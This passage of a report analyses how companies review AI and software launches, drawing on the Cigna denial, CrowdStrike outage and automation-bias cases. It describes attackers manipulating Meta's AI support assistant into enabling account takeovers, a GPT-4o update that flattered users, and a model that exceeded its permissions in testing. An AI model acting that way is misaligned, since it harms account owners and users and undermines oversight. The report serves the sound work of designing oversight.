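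Suppose a company's AI support assistant can already answer questions and explain how to recover a locked account. The product team now wants it to change the email address on an account when the user has lost access to the old address. The code change is short because human support staff already have a tool for this, and the assistant only needs permission to use it. On the intake form, the team describes the change as an improvement to customer support and writes that the system verifies the user's identity.

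| Route | What probably happens |
|---|---|
| Mandatory trigger | The change goes to a person because an AI agent is gaining a new power |
| Distance from past cases | It passes, because it resembles earlier updates to the assistant |
| Disagreement between models | It passes if every model accepts the statement about identity checks |
| Abstention | It passes, because the form is clear and complete |
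| Random selection | It has a 2% chance of reaching a person |
| Anyone's right to escalate | It reaches a person if, say, a security engineer notices it before launch |

Only the trigger is dependable here. Any method that relies on resemblance or confidence would treat the change as routine, even though whoever controls the email address can usually reset the password and take over the account.

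The human reviewer should first check how the assistant verifies who is asking. Many products ask the user to approve an agent's sensitive actions, and Microsoft describes such approval steps in its Copilot products. That doesn't help if the user is the attacker, who can simply approve the request. Confirmation has to come from something the real owner already controls, such as the old email address or a known device. A user who has lost both should go to a human support agent. The reviewer could also require a delay before the new address takes effect and a warning to the old one. Before launch, the team should have to show that a stranger's request fails on every code path that can change the address or reset the password.

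The takeovers of Instagram accounts in 2026 involved a similar power. Meta had announced its AI support assistant in December 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). The breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, according to a filing with Maine's attorney general that Gizmodo reported.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes how the system sent password reset links to unrelated email addresses that attackers gave the assistant. Meta wrote that the tool itself "functioned as intended" and blamed the missing address check on a bug in "a separate code path".

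The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* gives a somewhat different account, in which attackers persuaded the assistant to change the address on file. It cites a security site that called the incident a "confused deputy" attack, in which an attacker tricks a system into doing something the attacker has no permission to do. It also reports that attackers bypassed two-factor authentication, an extra login step. Meta disputes this, saying that attackers could log in only if the owner had not enabled that step. Meta has the login records, but it also has an interest in making the breach look smaller. SecurityWeek reports that Meta's total of 20,225 accounts is an upper limit, because in some cases the rightful owner may have logged in, rather than an attacker.

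It is not publicly known how Meta reviewed the assistant before launch, so the takeovers can't be counted as a failure of automated review. A human reviewer who examined only the assistant might have missed the fault, which Meta says was in separate code that the assistant could reach. When new agent powers trigger a review, it should therefore cover the whole path from the user's request to the change in the account. Meta says it will fix the address check before relaunching the tool and is examining similar recovery processes across its platforms.

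## Giving the human reviewer real authority

Sending the support assistant to a human reviewer achieves little if she can only sign off on a conclusion the AI has already reached. Her decision counts only if she is able to find a fault and if finding one would change the launch.

Suppose the AI tells the reviewer in a one-page summary that the assistant can now change email addresses and that the system verifies the user's identity. She can check whether the summary makes sense, but she can't discover from it that a second code path skips the verification. To find that out, she needs information that the AI did not select, such as the code, past complaints and a conversation with the engineers. She also needs enough time to follow the path and enough expertise to know how attackers take over accounts, or a security specialist she can call.

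A reviewer who finds a flaw has to be able to stop the launch. If she can only leave a comment, she is an adviser and the product team makes the decision. Meta reportedly moved its privacy reviewers toward this advisory role in February 2025, when it gave product teams the final say. Only a named executive should be able to overrule a reviewer, and only with a written reason.

A reviewer has a personal reason not to object if her bonus depends on how many launches she clears, or if her manager is responsible for the launch date. Paying her for objections would also be a mistake, because she would then hold back harmless changes. A company can instead have experienced reviewers from outside her team re-examine a sample of her decisions, including approvals, and judge her on the quality of those decisions.

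### 1.2 seconds per denial at Cigna

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, handled these reviews. Software called PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for that test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, a company doctor signed the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

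Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The doctors had the expertise and formal authority to disagree with the software, but not the time. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, a former Cigna medical director, Debbie Day, later alleged that the speed of reviews affected raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, although the spreadsheet ProPublica saw listed cases by doctor.

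Cigna disputes much of this. It describes PXDX as simple code-matching, without AI or algorithms, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and that the medical directors who review the mismatches have no incentive to deny claims. The 94% figure doesn't show how carefully anyone looked at the other 6%. And if the rule is simple enough to need no medical judgement, the doctor's signature only makes it look as if a doctor had used some.

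Appeals did little to expose the problem. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One who did, Nick van Terheyden, had to go to an outside reviewer. Seven months after his $350 vitamin D test, the reviewer read his records and found that the test was justified.

### The testers' doubts about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, even though some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the roll-out on 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April.

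In this case, OpenAI gave test results, not an AI reviewer's judgment, more weight than its expert testers' concerns. People often like being agreed with, so a trial that measures whether users like a model may reward sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy itself. The expert testers were the only check that picked up a sign of trouble. Some were more worried about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

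OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. This is harder than it sounds in hindsight, because testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI does not report how often this happens. A company could pause a launch for, say, three days whenever an expert tester has doubts, while the testers try to turn those doubts into a specific test. If they can't, a named executive decides whether to launch and records the objection.

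### Experiments on automation bias

Even reviewers with time and authority may defer to a machine too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, and in an error of omission, a person misses a problem the machine did not flag. Errors of omission are especially dangerous in risk review. If the AI escalates a feature because of its data retention, the reviewer may fix the retention period and never notice that strangers can see the data.

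Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms, each with a suggestion from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, with 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any.

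Wrong advice may mislead people whether it comes from a machine or another person. In a related experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label. A second human reviewer who reads the first reviewer's conclusion may therefore be no more independent than a person checking an AI.

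The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI discriminated. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

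Part of the difficulty may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. Rejecting any one applicant may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of rejections. A product reviewer who sees one ranking change at a time has the same problem, so someone else has to look for patterns across all the decisions.

Advice from language models can also improve people's decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians diagnosed cases better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources alone, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the clinicians and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In another randomised study, by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw visual explanations of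 the advice.

### Evidence that reviewers resist

Not every study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that did and four that did not. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who try to finish many small paid tasks as fast as possible and had no stake in the decisions. The evidence was much weaker or absent when specialists worked on tasks from their own jobs. The radiologists and the bankers are reasons not to rely on expertise alone, but the survey suggests that people check advice more carefully when they have a reason to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A company has some control over all three.

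*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) offers more direct but mixed evidence on privacy review. It is a collection of 5,000 synthetic messages, most of which contain clues that reveal little separately but something private together. For example, a guest who mentions a juice box by the bed, a fridge that stays cold and a list of carbohydrate grams has probably revealed that they have diabetes.

Four of the researchers audited 400 messages that a panel of language models had already accepted. They judged each message, then saw the panel's verdicts and could revise their own. Their final judgements differed from the panel's majority on 809 of 15,314 points, and in 802 of those the reviewer had failed something the panel had passed. The researchers infer that reviewers did not defer to the panel.

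The 802 objections show that the reviewers were willing to contradict the models. But the panel had already accepted these messages, so there were few failed points on which a more lenient person could disagree. The reviewers also agreed with the panel on 95% of points. Testing whether the verdicts swayed them would require comparing their judgements before and after they saw the verdicts, and the published figures use only the final judgements. The reviewers varied widely. One found no disqualifying fault in 192 of 200 reviews, and another in only 109.

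A second experiment, on 200 other messages, is less encouraging. The same four people first looked for the revealing clues themselves, then saw a list from Claude Opus 5 and could change their answers. Claude alone found 94 of the 126 groups of clues. The reviewers' final answers included 80 of those, left out the other 14, and added only two of the 32 that Claude had missed. On the main measure, scored from 0 to 100, the reviewers got 23 unaided and 54 with Claude's help, while Claude got 60 by itself.

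Four reviewers are a small sample, and language models planted and checked the clues, which may favour a model over a person. But a company usually adds a human reviewer to catch what the AI misses, and these reviewers caught very little of what the AI missed.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Results like these led Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, to object to oversight rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise bad systems. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and when something goes wrong, that person can take the blame instead of those who chose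 the system.

Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the agency's case. A company launching a feature has no equivalent of democratic approval, but its board or regulator could still ask for the same evidence.

One reply is that oversight sometimes works, so it should be tested. An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for the EU to make such tests mandatory. It cites child welfare specialists who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and the many users who spot chatbots' mistakes. It also reports an experiment by its writers in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. This reply disputes how often oversight fails, but its remedy is close to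 Green's.

Another reply is that a weak check is better than none, which is true if the company would have used the system anyway, because even an overworked reviewer catches something. But Green worries that the company might not have used the system without the reviewer's reassuring signature. A company can ask itself whether it would let the AI approve these changes if nobody looked at them. If not, it is relying on its reviewers to catch the AI's errors, and it needs evidence that they can.

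Someone has to answer for accepting a residual risk, which is another possible argument for human approval. The executive who set the workload can fairly be held responsible, but a reviewer with 1.2 seconds to decide and no power to refuse cannot.

### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

After an incident, companies may be tempted to require another sign-off. In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported on an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘Proceed with caution’* that the reported plans included requiring more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

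Amazon has denied, both to Fortune and in its own statement, that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. In the statement, Amazon also says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims.

Other internal documents suggest that Amazon did tighten its procedures in some way. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary reset covering about 335 critical systems. The accounts may be compatible, because Amazon could check critical systems more strictly without singling out engineers who use AI. The report of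 a sign-off rule remains disputed, and other companies shouldn't cite the rule as Amazon's practice.

A sign-off probably would not have prevented the one AI-related incident either. According to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. To catch the mistake, a senior engineer would have had to know that the wiki was outdated or check another source. Amazon blames its systems for letting one team's error have a wider impact than it should have.

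### Six minutes per case

Whether reviewers have time to check another source depends partly on their caseload. If a company has four reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews, and the automated system escalates 240 cases a day, the reviewers have 4 × 6 × 60 = 1,440 minutes in total, or six minutes per case. That is long enough to read the AI's summary and decide whether it sounds right, but rarely long enough to trace a code path or question an engineer.

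Cigna's doctors faced similar limits on more complex work. A follow-up by ProPublica, republished by the US doctors' group PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed a handling time of four minutes for requests to approve a treatment in advance. Day recalled medical directors telling her they could not do a good job in that time.

If a careful review takes 30 minutes, the four reviewers can complete 48 a day, and 240 would need 20 reviewers. The company could instead sort the cases first, so that reviewers spend two minutes on each of 200 simple cases and have 26 minutes for each of the other 40. But a two-minute clearance is still an approval, so fixed rules should decide which cases get the longer review. For example, a case that would give an AI agent a new power should always get the longer review.

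Reducing false alarms would help too. Each reviewer reads 60 cases a day, and if only five of the 240 cases are truly risky, each reviewer sees about one of them. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop relying on automated aids altogether. A more precise system would give reviewers more time for each case and more reason to take it seriously.

The company also has to decide how to handle a day with 360 escalations. If unreviewed cases ship after a deadline, some escalated cases will go out without review on busy days. If each reviewer is limited to 12 full reviews a day and the remaining cases wait, executives can see the shortage and either hire more reviewers or accept the delay. The company should estimate *d*, the share of harms that a reviewer catches in the threshold formula, from reviewers working at their normal pace rather than from experts with extra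 time.

### Procedures that keep reviewers checking

| Procedure | What it is meant to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's view | The reviewer adopts the AI's answer | Takes longer, and cannot reveal a danger that the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| Written reasons | Approval without thought | Reviewers may paste stock phrases or text written by AI |
| Caseload limits | Rushed decisions | Launches wait, or the company needs more staff |
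| Planted known-bad cases | Lapses of attention that nobody notices | Invented cases may be easier than real ones |
| Tracking how often people overrule the AI | Automatic agreement | The rate doesn't show whether they overrule the right cases |

Some experiments support having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that people rely on an AI less uncritically when they must decide first. In the second QuasiLeak-Bench experiment, which used this order, reviewers kept 43 of the 45 groups of clues they had already found themselves. The procedure seems to help reviewers keep what they have noticed, but it did not help these reviewers notice much more.

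When the AI escalates a case, the reviewer can tell that it suspects something. The company can hide which cases the AI escalated by mixing in randomly selected ones without labelling them. The AI's explanation should come after the reviewer's first judgement and should be easy to check. Explanations can increase over-reliance on the AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer takes little effort compared with solving the problem alone. For example, a link to the line of code that sends location data to an advertiser is more useful than a persuasive paragraph about privacy.

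Companies often require a written reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the machine, which makes agreeing quicker. Reviewers should give a short reason for every decision and include at least one fact they checked themselves, such as that a stranger's request failed on both code paths in a test account.

Planted cases give a direct estimate of *d*, the share of harmful changes that reviewers catch, and can also test the AI. If the company plants 40 harmful changes in a month and the reviewers catch 24, *d* is about 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. The software must stop planted changes from shipping even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that the company plants cases, though not which ones, and a single miss shouldn't count against anyone's pay.

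Companies can also run experiments on their own reviewers. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers for a machine-learning conference to a conservative or a permissive policy on using language models, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. A company could randomly assign its risk reviewers to two procedures and give both groups the same planted cases.

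The rate at which reviewers overrule the AI needs the most careful interpretation. Suppose the AI recommends approval in 100 cases and is wrong in ten of them. Two reviewers each overrule it ten times, a rate of 10%, but one catches eight of the wrong recommendations and the other catches one. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were like the second reviewer, because they rejected good and bad advice equally often. A target for the rate would only encourage token disagreements. A sudden fall from 10% to 1% is worth investigating, because either the AI has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking, and the planted cases can help to show which.

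## Trading speed against the chance of catching harm

Blind first judgements, written reasons and planted cases all take up reviewers' time. Product teams will ask whether the extra days help reviewers catch any harm, which depends on how reviewers use them.

### Where the days go

The delay comes from four steps: the case waits in a queue, someone gathers the facts, a reviewer examines what could go wrong, and the team fixes what the reviewer found. Suppose the location-sharing feature takes ten working days to get through review, with six in the queue, two for gathering facts, half a day for the examination and a day and a half for fixes. Software that cleared the simple cases ahead of it and filled in the intake form could save up to eight of those days without shortening the examination. Dropping the examination too would save only another half day, and nobody would be there to notice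 that strangers can see the user's location.

Some of the time a review spends on gathering missing facts and waiting in the queue is useful. A reviewer who asks an engineer for a missing fact sometimes learns something she didn't ask about, and other staff need some of the queue time to raise objections.

Speeding up the other two parts can lower the chance of catching harm. A reviewer with less time to think considers fewer ways to misuse the product, and a team with less time for fixes will argue that a safeguard can wait until after launch.

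Companies tend to report a single figure that combines the time spent waiting for a review with the time the review takes. RADAR's 35% cut in median review time, for example, covers both. To find out whether faster reviews are also less thorough, a company has to record when the wait and the review each start and end.

Adding an AI reviewer may not save much time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden* (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot, which reviews proposed code changes. In one comparison, changes reviewed by Copilot merged at a rate only about 4% higher than changes it did not review. When a bot had written the change, the rate was 21.5% lower. A quick AI review barely shortens the total delay if the change then waits for a person to decide.

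### What slow review costs

Slow review can make products less safe. If every review takes two weeks, a team has a reason to submit 20 changes as one. The reviewer then has to find one risky change among 20, and if something goes wrong after launch, the team has to work out which change caused it. Other teams avoid review, for instance by calling a launch an experiment.

Delay is most dangerous when the change is a security fix. Meta's upper estimate is that 20,225 Instagram accounts were taken over in about 44 days, or roughly 460 a day. At that rate, attackers would have taken over another 4,600 accounts during a ten-day review of the fix. So a company needs a fast route for urgent fixes, with the full review afterwards. Teams will call everything urgent if they can, so the route should be open only to changes that switch something off or narrow access, and software can check that a change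 does one of these.

Drug regulation involves the same tradeoff on a larger scale. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) points out that getting drugs to market faster can save lives but also raises questions about their safety.

The best-known evidence against slow approval in software comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Its 2019 survey found that teams needing approval from an outside body delivered more slowly, and that their changes failed no less often. The survey can't show that the approvals were useless, because companies with fragile software may add them after an outage. It also counted only changes that broke or degraded a service, which leaves out privacy and social harms, where an outside approver is more likely to help.

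The finding also predates AI-written code. DORA put the adoption of AI coding tools at 90% by 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure but warns that DORA's measures rest on the assumption that people write the code.

### Twice the code, less human review

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year using AI. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

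Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already more productive. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using coworkers' output in the same months to account for company-wide trends. With this stricter method, they estimated that AI use increased output by a factor of about 1.46 among the 564 developers with enough data. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so other companies should probably expect a smaller increase.

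Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing code grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the reviews changed:

| Share of proposed changes | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
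| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate the shift because the volume of changes also tripled. For every 100 changes the company made at the start, it later made 310. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the later 310, so the number of changes without human review rose roughly ninefold.

The share of changes that undid an earlier change, called reverts, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that merge and revert rates miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

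A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Privacy and social harms seldom leave a record, so they may never lead to a revert. A revert rate also counts a spelling mistake the same as a data leak. He and colleagues partly accounted for repairs by checking whether developers followed an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same code repository within 14 days. Developers were no more likely to follow the change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but the data did not show whether the fix touched the same files as the AI-written change.

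The number of faults can also grow even when their share of all changes does not. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Users are affected by the number of faults, whatever their share of the changes.

The merge rate is weaker evidence still, because a lenient reviewer merges more changes. Review time may be more telling. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than the same developers' other changes, after adjusting for size. They went through no more rounds of revision, so the extra time probably wasn't spent on rework. Human reviewers had not become any faster, and the company kept up by sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead, starting late in the study.

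Other code projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the typical gap between these and AI-assisted changes was 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific accounts may explain it. In *On Autopilot* (2026), a study of open-source software, most changes written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members.

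### Approvals just before a deadline

Software companies rarely follow a change long enough to learn whether a hurried approval did harm. Drug regulators do, and a 1992 change at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created something close to a natural experiment. Until then, the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies if it reviewed nine out of ten drugs by a deadline, and tens of millions of dollars depended on meeting that target.

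*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) first examined when drug approvals came. For urgently needed drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the approval rate was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to a twelfth of that peak. No such peak existed before 1992. For ordinary drugs, the peak was in the twelfth month until Congress shortened the deadline to ten months in 1997. The peak then moved to the tenth month, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

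In a comparison of 337 drugs after approval, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the other drugs' odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, and 6.92 times their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. If 5% of the other drugs later needed such a warning, about 15% of the drugs approved near a deadline would have needed one. The drugs approved near a deadline also had more safety alerts. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal ratio is probably based on few drugs.

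Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for each drug's disease, novelty and priority, and for the maker's experience. They also compared the hurried drugs with ones that the FDA had approved after a similar time under the old system, and got similar results. Difficulty could still explain the findings, but the explanation would have to apply only after 1992. A 2008 article by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had provoked a dispute with FDA officials, and the 2012 study covers a longer period.

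Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that deadlines cut short the late discussions about labels and managing a drug's risks, which may be how the deadlines cause harm. In a product review, the equivalent stage is when a team fixes what the reviewer found. Carpenter and colleagues add that the deadlines could still do more good than harm if patients gain enough from getting drugs sooner.

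Regulators can rush approvals even when no law sets a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those that had moved through the process fastest.

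Most product teams have a quarterly target or a launch event to meet. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in a busy period go through another review before final approval. A company could do the same with approvals from the last two days before a launch. It can also check its records for a surge in approvals. If reviewers clear twice as many cases in the last week of each quarter and find fewer problems per case, deadlines are influencing their decisions.

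### Shortened testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one of them called this "reckless".

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness (The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development security tests come under pressure*). A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing "checkpoints", earlier versions of a model that developers go on changing. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's safety practices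 "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested it was not "very fair" to describe its testing as reduced.

Both accounts could be accurate. Automation can run 10,000 standard questions overnight, so cutting testing time from months to days doesn't have to mean running fewer tests. But it doesn't give experts more time to invent new attacks, and the testers were complaining about how little time they had themselves. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI launched that same month, had passed its automated tests, and only the human testers had raised concerns. Counting the serious problems found in each week of testing would help settle the dispute. If testers were still finding new ones in the eighth week, a one-week test would have missed them.

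Dropping a test is different from running it faster. Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, broadly liked it but told his followers that OpenAI had abandoned a promise to test models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering.

### Two launches that testing stopped

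Testing is worth the delay only if a bad result can stop the launch. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. Meta also decided not to launch a chatbot after its own testing found problems, as New Mexico's case against the company revealed.

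In both cases, a company gave up a product it had already paid to build. A small launch would have been a poor substitute for the tests, because an AI agent that exceeds its permissions can harm people who never signed up to use it, and a chatbot can harm a child in its first conversation. But two stopped launches don't show how often testing works, because companies have more reason to publicise the products they held back than the faults they missed.

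### What a staged release can replace

Some faults are easier to find by launching. In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. This works well for crashes, slow pages and broken buttons, which appear quickly, do little damage and disappear when the company withdraws the change. For such faults, a staged release can replace much of the human review.

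It works less well for rare harms. Suppose a feature seriously harms one user in 100,000, and the company has 100 million users. A release to 1% of them reaches a million people and harms about ten. If each victim has a 5% chance of reporting the harm, the chance that the company receives at least one report is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

So the company would probably hear nothing, widen the release and harm about 1,000 people in all. It would then receive about 50 reports.

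Releasing the feature to more people at first would make a report more likely, but it would also harm more people. For a 95% chance of at least one report, the first stage would have to reach about six million users and harm about 60 of them. Making harm easier to report is better. If a quarter of victims reported it instead of one in 20, the original 1% release would have a better than 90% chance of producing a report, with no additional victims. Someone would still have to recognise that one message among thousands of complaints described a serious fault.

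How long a limited release lasts matters as much as how many people it reaches. A company that widens a release after two days will miss harms that develop slowly, such as those from a ranking change, and private harms such as stalking may produce no reports at all. Attackers may also ignore a feature until it reaches enough accounts to be worth their effort, so a first week without attacks is weak evidence that the feature is secure. Where the harm is permanent, stopping the release can protect other users but doesn't help those already harmed.

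The choice of first users can also hide a harm. If only 2% of users are teenagers, a random release to a million people includes about 20,000 of them. If the feature harms one in 10,000 teenagers, the company can expect it to harm two of them and will probably receive no report. Testing on more teenagers would make the harm easier to detect, but it would also expose more children to a risk in order to measure it. A person should examine such a feature before anyone uses it.

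### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. An automated validator had approved the update, and CrowdStrike had not released it in stages. The validator was conventional software, not AI, but an AI reviewer could fail in the same way.

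CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is software that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike changes the sensor's code relatively slowly, and each new version of the sensor for Windows goes through Microsoft's certification tests. To respond to new attacks, the company also sends out small files of matching rules, which the sensor reads without a change to its code. CrowdStrike classes these files as configuration data.

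CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February of that year, when the company added a new type of rule for detecting attacks on the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the test rules, including all those in the fixed set of 12 automated test cases, had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value during testing.

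The new rule type passed a stress test, and CrowdStrike released the first rule of that type on 5 March. Three more followed in April. All four worked as expected, but they all had wildcards in the 21st position, so their success didn't show whether a rule that checked for a specific value there would work.

On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st position. The validator passed both because it checked them against the definition, which specified 21 inputs. When Windows next notified the sensor of activity on one of those channels, the sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, read past the end of its list, and crashed the computer.

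The validator compared one description with another, but the fault was a mismatch between the description and the code. An AI reviewer makes the same mistake if it checks an intake form against a design document that the same team wrote. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024), the company relied on the March testing, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. None of these three seemingly separate reasons for confidence involved a test of the 21st input.

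A human reviewer might well have missed the mismatch too, since it had gone unnoticed through months of development and testing. A staged release would very probably have exposed it, because the crash was immediate and obvious, and detecting it did not depend on a victim filing a report. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 10,000 computers, it could have stopped the release after harming about one in 800 of the machines that eventually crashed.

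Withdrawing the file would not have been enough for those 10,000 computers, because a machine that keeps crashing may not run long enough to receive a correction. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online. A company can easily reverse a change and still leave customers with days of work.

CrowdStrike has since changed the sensor to check that an input exists before reading it, and the validator now rejects rules that need more inputs than the sensor supplies. The tests now try a specific value in every field. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code and processes.

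CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group first, then to larger and larger groups, and waits at each step to collect data on crashes and false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to accept new rules. Each hour of waiting leaves some customers without protection against a new attack, so CrowdStrike has to weigh that risk against the risk of a faulty rule when it decides how long to wait. Even a short wait is far better than none, because a crash like the one in July would show up within the first hour.

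## Testing and auditing the automated reviewer

CrowdStrike's validator had a clean record partly because no test had used the faulty input, and an automated risk reviewer can have a clean record for the same reason. Before letting the reviewer approve anything, a company should test it on past cases, run it alongside the people who still make the decisions, and plant dangerous changes to see whether it stops them. The company has to keep running these checks afterward because the model, the rules and the products all change.

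### Old incidents as test cases

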